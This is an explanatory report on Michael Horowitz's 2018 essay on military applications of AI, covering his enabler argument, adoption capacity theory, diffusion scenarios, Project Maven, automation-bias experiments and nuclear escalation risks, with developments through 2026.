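# Michael Horowitz's 2018 essay "The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence"

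## What is the essay, and what does it argue?

*The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence* (2018) is a short essay by the American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for armed forces and how it might affect relations between states. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for its coverage of nuclear weapons, published it on 23 April 2018. Horowitz's central claim is that AI is an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He concludes that its effect on military power and conflict will depend on how militaries and policymakers use it.

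In 2018 Horowitz was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and associate director of Perry World House, the university's institute for global affairs, according to NTI's *Michael Horowitz on "A Stable Nuclear Future?"* (2018), a notice of a lecture he gave that November at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. He was already known for *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a book about how new ways of fighting spread from one country to another, and how the money and reorganisation they require affect the balance of power. He was therefore used to the kind of comparison the essay makes between AI and earlier technologies. He later worked at the Pentagon, from 2022 to 2024, and was back at Penn as director of Perry World House by the time he gave an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military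 Systems* (2026).

The essay was the first of five in a series that the Bulletin produced with the Stanley Foundation, an American foundation concerned with international security, and published over a single week. In its announcement, *An expert collection on the military applications of AI* (2018), the magazine presented the series as advice on how to manage an "explosion" of military AI research around the world. Horowitz wrote the general survey, and the other four essays covered narrower subjects: Lora Saalman's *Fear of false negatives: AI and China's nuclear posture*, William Regli's *Defending against "The Entertainment"*, Kerstin Vignard's *Manifestos and open letters: Back to the future?*, and Peter Asaro's *Why the world needs to regulate autonomous weapons, and soon*.

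### The moment it answered

Horowitz opens by writing that AI is "having a moment" in national security, even if the public still pictures the humanoid robots of the *Terminator* films. He gives three examples to show how widely the subject was being discussed. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence, the businessman Elon Musk feared that it could set off a third world war, and Russian president Vladimir Putin had declared that leadership in AI would be essential to global power.

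In September 2017, Putin announced that Russia intended to pursue AI and added that "whoever becomes the leader in this field will rule the world". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) quotes the remark. This briefing for the US Congress came out three days after Horowitz's essay and is a good record of what Washington knew and believed at the time. It also cites a strategy that the Chinese government released on 20 July 2017, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the same month as Putin's speech, Musk predicted on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017), a commentary on the law and national security website Lawfare, quoted the tweet while criticizing the fear, and often hyperbole, that advances in AI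 had begun to provoke.

Bostrom was worried about a machine far more capable than any person, while Musk and Putin were talking about rivalry between governments. Specialists mark this difference by distinguishing general AI, a system with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, from narrow AI, which is built for one limited task such as recognising objects in images or playing a game. According to the Congressional Research Service, every AI system in existence in April 2018 was narrow, and experts generally thought general AI was many decades away. Horowitz wrote about AI that armed forces could buy or build. In a longer article the following month, *Artificial Intelligence International Competition and the Balance of Power* (2018), he explicitly framed the military question in terms of advances in narrow AI.

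Most narrow AI at the time relied on machine learning. In this method, programmers run an algorithm over a large set of examples to produce a statistical model, rather than writing the rules for a task themselves, and then apply the model to new cases. A model trained on enough pictures can learn to find cats in online videos or, with different pictures, suspicious activity in drone footage of Syria. The Congressional Research Service used these two examples to explain why so much commercial AI also has a military use.

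The Pentagon was already trying this with drone footage. Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, began in April 2017 under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence. Its job was to get AI into existing military systems quickly and so show the rest of the department what the technology could do. It started with video from the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts were spending hours searching drone footage for anything worth acting on, and Maven's team gave them computer-vision software that picked out apparent hostile activity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team first put these tools into 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by mid-2018. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies Maven as the US military's first operational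 system to use deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of processing.

Google had taken on the software work for Project Maven, and thousands of its employees signed a petition against the company's part in a military project. On 1 June 2018, less than six weeks after Horowitz's essay appeared, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. According to The Nation (2026), Maven's head, the Air Force general Jack Shanahan, reassigned the work to the defence technology company Palantir, whose algorithms enabled Maven to identify potential targets for armed Predator drones. Maven has since grown well beyond its original task of finding militants' hideouts. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the reporter Katrina Manson discusses her book on the history of Maven, which her interviewer describes as a programme for applying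 AI to both targeting and logistics.

While Maven's engineers worked on software for analysts, diplomats in Geneva were debating machines that might operate without an analyst. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, pursues a set goal within limits without step-by-step human direction. The Congressional Research Service defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose its own targets and attack them with no more human input. If a person must choose the targets first, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. Maven's first software fit neither description, because it did not fire weapons and it gave its results to people.

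A group of government experts met from 9 to 13 April 2018 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The meeting ended ten days before Horowitz's essay came out. Kumar (2018) summarized it in the *FLI April, 2018 Newsletter* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wanted tighter limits on such weapons. Nearly every delegation agreed that people should keep control over autonomous weapons, but many disagreed about what "meaningful human control" means. The institute counted 26 states that endorsed a ban, including China, Austria, Colombia and Djibouti, which joined during the talks. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new international law. China's position therefore differed from those of the United States and Russia, the other two powers that matter most in Horowitz's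 essay. The Congressional Research Service reported the same month that China was developing several types of autonomous military vehicle, but this is compatible with endorsing a ban, because a vehicle that drives itself need not carry a weapon that picks its own targets.

Asaro, writing at the end of the Bulletin's week, thought that fears of an AI arms race had made the Geneva talks more urgent. Horowitz's essay is broader in scope than the talks were. It covers the whole range of possible military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

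### The argument, in its own order

Horowitz sets aside the rhetoric of revolution and asks what consequences military AI is likely to have. He sets out to explain what AI is and how it compares with past technological changes, what militaries might use it for, what could limit that use, and how military applications could affect international politics. His opening paragraphs take a position on each of these subjects.

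Horowitz states categorically that AI is an enabler, a technology with no single purpose that improves many other things, like electricity or the combustion engine. A forecast about "AI and war" in general therefore has little content until someone specifies the application. Comparisons with electricity were common at the time. CNAS recalled that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had claimed in January 2018 that AI would have a "more profound" impact than electricity. Unlike Pichai, Horowitz uses the comparison to describe what kind of technology AI is, and he leaves open how large its effect will be.

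Project Maven illustrates this well, though the match is obvious only in hindsight. When the project began, the Pentagon added software to its existing chain of drones, video feeds and analysts rather than acquiring a new weapon, so an observer counting aircraft would have noticed no change. The Congressional Research Service made a related point about procurement, that buying AI will not generally produce countable items because the algorithm becomes part of a larger system.

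In *The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence*, Horowitz says AI could make everything from logistics to battlefield planning faster and more accurate, and could help people make decisions. He argues that this promise is driving armed forces around the world to speed up their research and development. These uses are mostly unglamorous, unlike the robots in his first paragraph, and they resemble what American agencies were working on. The Congressional Research Service listed research in intelligence analysis, logistics, cyberspace operations, command and control, and various autonomous vehicles. It also counted 137 projects at the Central Intelligence Agency that used AI in some way, for tasks such as labelling images and predicting terrorist attacks or civil unrest from open sources.

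The attraction of AI differs from country to country. Horowitz argues that it offers the United States a new way to keep its military superiority, possibly at lower cost and with less risk to its soldiers. It offers others, especially Russia and China, a chance to disrupt that superiority, which he thinks may be worth even more. Presumably, a leading country that adopts AI well only keeps its lead and saves some money and lives, while a country that is behind might overtake it and so has more to gain from a gamble. Horowitz does not predict that Russia or China will succeed, and the evidence in 2018 would not have supported such a prediction. China had a published plan and was concentrating on faster and better-informed decisions as well as on vehicles, while Russia's main interest, according to the Congressional Research Service, was robotics.

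Horowitz also cautions against seeing the competition as mainly military. In his view, leadership in AI is at least as much an economic matter as anything else. Spending at the time supports him: American technology companies invested an estimated 20 to 30 billion dollars in AI in 2016, more than thirty times the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending of just over 600 million that fiscal year. The comparison is rough. The Congressional Research Service, which reports both figures, warns that each organisation defines AI in its own way and that the Pentagon's AI money was spread across budget lines with other names. Still, no plausible change in definitions would close a gap that large. An armed force that wanted good AI in 2018 had to get much of it from companies whose main customers were civilians, and Google's exit from Maven showed how awkward that dependence could become.

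On limits, Horowitz makes two separate points. Nobody knows how fast AI research will move or in what direction, so the promise may turn out to be more hype than reality. And even where the technology works, worries about its safety and reliability could restrict how militaries choose to employ it. The verb "choose" matters here, because it puts part of the limit in the judgment of commanders and officials: a general who does not trust a system can decline to use it, whatever it scores in a test. (How such systems fail, and how a failure might spread into a crisis, is a large subject of its own.)

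Horowitz's warning about hype put him closer to the sceptics than most people writing on the topic, but he was not a sceptic himself. Among the analysts surveyed by the Congressional Research Service, a small number expected AI to have minimal impact on combat, and a larger number expected at least an evolutionary effect and perhaps a revolutionary one. Horowitz allows that AI might have minimal impact, yet he also calls its potential military impact "clear". These positions are consistent, because one can be fairly sure what a technology would do for an army if it worked and still be unsure when, or whether, it will work.

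Horowitz turns last to international politics, where his claim that AI is an enabler matters most. If the consequences depend on the application, AI has no single effect on the likelihood of war or on who would win one. Software that gets spare parts to a base on time and software that advises a leader during a nuclear alert are both military AI, but there is no reason to expect them to affect relations between states in the same way.

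The literature on AI and nuclear weapons often refers to strategic stability, a condition in which no rival feels pressed to strike first or escalate, even in a crisis. It rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides are sure they have this capability, neither gains by firing first or has to rush. A week after Horowitz's essay, the Bulletin published *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), in which Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon. Horowitz took up the question in his lecture at the NTI that November and returned to it in a 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

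## Why call AI an enabler rather than a weapon, and what follows for military power?

Horowitz compares AI to electricity rather than to a weapon. He explains his reasoning at length in *Artificial Intelligence International Competition and the Balance of Power*, published a month after the Bulletin essay, which sorts technologies by what people design them to do. Telephones connect people, railways carry them, and munitions such as bullets and missiles inflict damage. Electricity fits none of these groups, and Horowitz places AI with it. AI is therefore broader than a missile, a submarine or a tank, and could become part of all three. Anyone who knows a missile's range, accuracy and warhead can say a good deal about what it would do in a war, but nobody can do the same for AI.

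Horowitz describes three military uses of AI. It can direct machines, such as tanks, aircraft, ships or swarms of drones, without a person steering them. It can interpret information, for example by labelling the objects in a photograph. It can also help with command and control, which means directing forces in a battle, by analysing large amounts of data and making forecasts that a commander or another algorithm can act on. Similar techniques often serve both civilian and military purposes. Software performs much the same task when it tags holiday pictures, finds products in a shop or searches drone footage for Project Maven.

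To Horowitz, AI therefore has no single military effect. The effect depends on the use, which force has it, and how that force has organised itself around it. He made the same point eight years later, telling the Texas National Security Review that the data, the algorithm and the use case all matter. A chatbot trained on the whole internet, he said, will not help anyone spot a Russian missile launch sooner, because that task needs specialised data. He also wanted people to compare an algorithm with whatever did the job before, since even an error-prone algorithm might replace a human who made more errors.

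A technology with many uses can still change most armies in the same way, as the combustion engine did when it made them faster. Horowitz expects something similar of AI, which he thinks could raise the pace of operations even where people keep the final decision to use lethal force. His inference from AI's many uses holds best for the question that interests him most, which is who gains and loses power.

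### Inventing a technology and using it well

Horowitz's main historical example is the aircraft carrier, which the British invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in the battleship, used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, and this transformed naval warfare. Other countries found this use of carriers hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and China, after two decades, was only beginning to gain real competence in 2018.

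Horowitz finds the same pattern on land. Every European country got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly. In 1940 France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better plan for using them together and won the Battle of France. Horowitz therefore distinguishes new technology from military innovation, by which he means a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights. By that standard, AI had not yet produced a military innovation in 2018.

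Horowitz uses what he calls adoption capacity theory to predict who will manage such a change. According to the theory, how fast an innovation spreads and whom it helps depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether armed forces can build on commercial technology. The organisational demands are greatest when an innovation alters what a force regards as its main job or threatens its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force. High costs keep poor countries out, but even rich countries can fail to make the organisational changes, and Horowitz regards such failures as a key way in which the balance of power changes.

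The American military could easily accept Maven's software because it sped up the analysis of drone footage without threatening any prestigious group. But the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have led to an armed aircraft that competed with crewed ones. The Navy chose instead to buy the MQ-25, a drone that refuels aircraft such as the F-35. Horowitz thought that if the United States fell behind, people might later see this decision as an early warning.

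Horowitz admits that the theory fits AI imperfectly. He developed it for major innovations that already existed, and in 2018 the military use of AI was less advanced than tanks were when they first appeared in the First World War. He could identify what would decide the outcome but couldn't predict it, so he worked through two scenarios.

### Two scenarios for who gains

Both scenarios concern diffusion, the spread of a technology or way of fighting from one country to others. The faster the diffusion, the smaller the first-mover advantage, which is the lasting benefit a country gains by adopting a military technology before its rivals. AI is hard to place in either scenario because it is software that takes a great deal of hardware to make. A remotely piloted Reaper drone and a self-flying version would look the same, since only the software would differ. Training an advanced algorithm takes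 expensive computers, but the finished product needs far less computing power and spreads more easily.

Suppose first that armed forces get their AI from commercial technology. Other countries would soon catch up with any leader, because companies in many countries have a profit motive to develop or copy AI, and many researchers publish their work. Google, for example, released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, to the public in 2015. Horowitz thought that firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. Rivals would then have systems of similar quality and would try to win by having more of them, or by training and planning better. He compared this to the contest over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late 19th century, which involved many countries, rather than to the space race between two governments. Scharre (2019), in *Military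 Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, found broad interest in AI, counting at least two dozen countries with national plans for it.

The most valuable military AI might instead have no civilian counterpart. Companies have little use for an algorithm that runs a battle, although Horowitz allows that one might want something similar to run a whole factory. Even image recognition would need extra protection against hacking and deception before a force could rely on it in combat. Rivals would have to steal such systems or work out how they worked by observing them, which has proved especially hard with stealth aircraft. If the computing were very expensive, only the richest countries and companies could afford it, which would also limit the spread of military AI.

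In that case the United States, China and perhaps Russia would pull ahead of other countries, but they could also overtake one another. Horowitz thought the leading power was most likely to fail to reorganise, because a military that believes it is ahead sees little reason to change. China might gain an advantage in the Asia-Pacific if it developed battle-management algorithms sooner than the United States or was more willing to use them.

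### Which scenario the evidence favours

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points towards the commercial scenario. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. The gap between these open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose weights companies keep private, roughly measures how fast AI spreads.

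In 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the commentator's newsletter Faster, Please!, judged Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be about as good as the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which is of more direct military interest. Even seven months is far shorter than the decades navies spent learning to use carriers.

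Building the best models is still very expensive. The international relations scholar Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in American data centres would reach $3 trillion by 2029. Horowitz's condition for the leaders to pull ahead has therefore been partly met, but a country can avoid most of the expense by downloading an open-weight model. It may also be able to use a commercial model instead. Anthropic reported that an adversary linked to Iran had used its commercial model, Claude, to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

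Drones in Ukraine show how even modest AI can help an ordinary soldier. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, discussed drones that use AI to recognise a target and steer towards it over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Ukrainian operators had told Joshi that, without this help, elite pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 per cent of the time and average pilots perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. With AI guidance, he said, the rate was above 80 per cent after about 30 minutes of training. He was relying on the companies and other groups that build the systems, which have reason to exaggerate, but even half that rate would be a large gain for an average pilot. Horowitz calls the broader trend "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to fire in large numbers.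 In 2018 he had suggested that AI might make numbers matter again, after decades in which armed forces bought fewer and better machines.

The United States used AI on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Lindsay explains in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Maven identifies possible targets from satellite and other intelligence data, while Claude, which runs inside it, helps planners sort the information and set priorities. He calls Claude a decision support system, not a weapon, which is close to the distinction Horowitz drew in 2018.

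The American military and a group linked to Iran both used Claude, but only the Americans had the satellites, aircraft, munitions and trained staff to turn its output into a thousand strikes in a day. Lindsay attributes this ability to many decades of investment and experience. Horowitz's commercial scenario looks right about how quickly AI models spread, but the ability to fight with them spreads much more slowly, as adoption capacity theory would predict.

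### Could general AI give one country a decisive lead?

All of this assumes that rivals can catch up, which might not be true of general AI. If a system became good enough at AI research to improve itself, the first country to own it might extend its lead each month and use that lead to stop others from building their own. The comparison with electricity is less useful here because electricity does not improve itself. Lindsay quotes two well-known statements of the idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that general AI would provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

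Horowitz answered this argument twice in 2025. He told ChinaTalk that it makes two doubtful assumptions: that general AI will arrive at a single moment and immediately bring a jump in capability, and that a technical breakthrough is the same as a government adopting it. He worried that American companies would lead the world in AI but that China, despite developing it later, would put it to use faster.

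Horowitz also doubted that a country would attack a rival to stop it from developing general AI first. The attacker would have to believe that it knew exactly what to hit and when, that developing general AI second would be worthless, and that the rival's general AI would probably negate even the attacker's nuclear deterrent. A government with even slight doubts would do better to try to catch up than to start a war with a nuclear power.

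Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) give the other answer in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that draws on the history of electricity. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning is electrical, but Alessandro Volta's battery didn't come until 1799, and Nikola Tesla's work on alternating current didn't come until the late 1880s. Most homes had no power outlets for many years after that. Nobody captured the world market or kept others from innovating. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford was the first to dominate the car market, through better production rather than better engines. Horowitz and Kahn add that researchers cannot agree on what general AI is, so nobody knows where the finish line of this supposed race is. They advise Washington to treat competition with China as a marathon and to concentrate on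 getting AI into wide use.

Part of this reply is now outdated. In 2018 Horowitz excluded general AI from his longer article, partly because experts disagreed widely about when it might come. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers thought an AI system would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049, and about three-quarters thought it could take until 2090. He expected narrow applications to be the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. Less than eight years later, American planners were using Claude, a general-purpose language model, to help choose targets in Iran.

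In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn still listed shallow reasoning among the weaknesses of the most advanced models. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which computing problems are hard, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Proving a theorem is different from writing a best-seller, and mathematicians don't face an enemy trying to deceive them. Still, arguments about military power can no longer rely on the expectation that AI will improve slowly.

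The point about adoption still holds, because it does not depend on AI advancing slowly. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that armed forces were probably underestimating how quickly AI would advance, but that bureaucracy and budgets could still keep a more autonomous combat aircraft out of service until 2040. He had seen the problem at the Pentagon, where officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget into thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

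Cyberattack is a harder case for Horowitz because it needs no new factories. Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity is about as long as the lead that worries the officials in *AI 2027*. In the same interview, Horowitz warned against believing in magic cyber weapons that can break into any network at will, and recalled how hard it was to carry out Stuxnet, the Israeli sabotage of Iranian facilities. This is a fair description of past attacks by human experts, but it is weaker evidence about attacks by systems far more capable than those of 2026. The history of electricity gives little support to either side on that question.

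### Would commercial AI work as well in war?

Lindsay is more sceptical than Horowitz. He puts the chance of general AI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, a forecast that looks much less safe after the results of 2026. His earlier argument, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), does not depend on that forecast. It treats AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions, which means filling in missing information with statistics. As predictions become less expensive, what people need alongside them becomes more valuable, above all good data and the judgment to decide what to predict and what to do about it.

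In peacetime, a ride-hailing firm can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of countless earlier trips, while human drivers handle the crowded streets. Laws and shared technical standards also keep its working conditions stable. War offers much less data and stability. It is rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods. Leaders also often disagree about what they are fighting for, which makes it hard to define the software's goal.

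Lindsay supports this with a case from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project. He argued that nobody could write reliable software for a battle in which the enemy might change its weapons on the day of the attack, or test it realistically beforehand. Lindsay grants that machine learning is more impressive than the AI Parnas knew, but he thinks that war is as complex as ever.

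Lindsay's argument is compatible with the claim that AI is an enabler, and he also compares AI to electricity. Factories at first just replaced their steam engines with dynamos, and the deeper change came later, with assembly lines that took advantage of distributed power. But his argument casts some doubt on Horowitz's commercial scenario, because commercial AI could reach every army quickly and still do less for them than it does for an advertising company. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mostly in their more orderly settings, and to become more bureaucratic to make it work.

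In 2023 Horowitz joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, but within three years AI was helping to produce targets by the thousand in the Iran war. His argument about judgment has held up better. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

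Data was a problem too. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed to the error. Earlier experience gives little reason to assume AI makes strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the first American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

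Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that these casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such mistakes if it merely copies what people already do. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He said armed forces don't get tools that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

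## How could military AI cause accidents or escalation?

In the Bulletin essay, Horowitz lists speed as an attraction of military AI, and safety and reliability as concerns that could limit how armed forces use it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) examine these dangers in more detail. They distinguish accidental escalation, in which a country does something it never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without realising that it has crossed an opponent's red line. A drone that attacks a ship because of a software fault would be an accident. A drone sent to follow a submarine could cause inadvertent escalation if the submarine turned out to carry the rival's nuclear missiles.

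### Why the systems fail

Many accidents begin with brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail suddenly in conditions unlike those it was built or trained for. In 2007, a software fault caused a group of F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Older military software of this kind follows if-then rules that people wrote, so it does badly in situations the rules don't cover. Machine learning can fail similarly when a new case differs from its training examples.

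Armed forces can make a system less brittle by training it on more varied examples, but for nuclear early warning there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks to train it on. Engineers would have to use simulated attacks, which would reflect their own guesses about what a real one would look like. Writing rules by hand would not solve the problem, because analysts don't know for certain which signs would precede an attack. As Horowitz and colleagues point out, a country preparing to strike first might look just like one preparing to retaliate because it thinks it is about to be hit. Machine learning could still flag unusual activity, but people would have to work out what the activity meant.

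Enemies can also make a system fail by feeding the finished system misleading inputs that it misidentifies with high confidence, or by tampering with its training data (data poisoning). In 2019 Horowitz and his co-authors knew of no complete defence against misleading inputs and judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. A nuclear power would have little reason to make its rival see a false attack, since the rival might launch a real one in response. It would have more reason to hide a real attack, and a third party might want to cause either a false alarm or a missed attack.

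### Why human supervision may not prevent an accident

Having a person make the final decision does not always prevent accidents. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had that authority in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War and killed three people. The crews had believed incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question" and blamed the accidents partly on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own better judgment or other evidence.

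In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested who is most likely to defer to a machine. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

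People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. These figures measure how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them, because switching was the right choice when the advice was good. The estimate for those with the most background is also less certain, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

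A later experiment measured the errors directly in future officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Cadets also switched answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

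The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets were already better at identifying the aircraft, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for that, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They also took part for course credit rather than in real combat. The experiment tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a danger because the machine gave no warning.

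Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Some of them may have been sure of their own answers, but such errors can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Training would therefore need to teach people when to doubt machines, not just to doubt them.

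### When to believe an alarm

Even an excellent warning system for rare events will give mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a system checks for incoming missiles once a minute and never misses an attack. It gives a false alarm once in a million checks, and each check is independent of the others. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it gives about one false alarm every two years. If the chance of an attack in any given year is 1 in 1,000, then in 1,000 years the system would give about 526 false alarms and one real one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore about 0.2 per cent.

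Even if engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would still be about five of them for every real attack. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack this year were 1 in 10, as someone might believe during a severe crisis, an alarm from the original system would have a 16 per cent chance of being real. An alarm would therefore be far more credible during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

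In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on watch when the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. Petrov's job was to alert the Soviet leadership if the United States attacked, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead.

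Petrov later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and had put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50. That estimate is much too high given the numbers in the illustration, but nobody could have given him reliable numbers, and relations between the superpowers were very tense. The illustration also assumes that each check is independent. If a single fault produced all five reported launches, they were no better as evidence than one.

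Oko's sensors had measured a flash, but the screen displayed a missile strike warning. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that displaying only a flash would have made it clearer that somebody still had to interpret the signal, although officers expecting missiles have little time to do so.

A computer can also reinforce what its users already believe. During the Cold War the KGB built a program, VRYAN, to track the balance of power and determine when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send information that matched their leaders' fear of an American attack, and the program's assessments then strengthened that fear. In November 1983, less than two months after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union reportedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. The fault lay in biased data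 and in leaders who, as Horowitz and colleagues suggest, may have trusted numbers too readily because many had trained as engineers.

Governments also disagree about which error is worse. American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials, according to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and his co-authors cite, worry more that their system will miss a surprise attack that could destroy their nuclear forces. A country with that fear has reason to make its warning system more sensitive, which will cause more false alarms.

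### From a faster war to a nuclear one

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes one way that the use of AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear war. Armed forces want AI partly to operate at machine speed, which is too fast for people to follow step by step. If both sides speed up, a government may fear that it could lose a conventional war, or that its leaders could be killed, before it can decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

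The government might respond by adopting launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before any missile has landed. Or it might delegate authority in advance, so that commanders could fire without waiting for an order. Either policy protects against a sudden defeat, but it leaves less time for the decision or fewer people involved in it. Under launch on warning, a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed could lead directly to a nuclear strike.

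There is good evidence for the start of this chain, that AI speeds up military operations. Before the Iran war, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues write that during the war, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show whether a nuclear power would respond to such speed by loosening control over its nuclear weapons.

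Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that military AI would lead to escalation. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly, so faster defeat is not a wholly new problem. He adds that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other. Armed forces also want weapons that work and that they can control, especially nuclear weapons, so they have strong reasons not to give an unreliable algorithm the power to start a war. AI could also give leaders more time to think if it detected real launches or recognised false alarms sooner.

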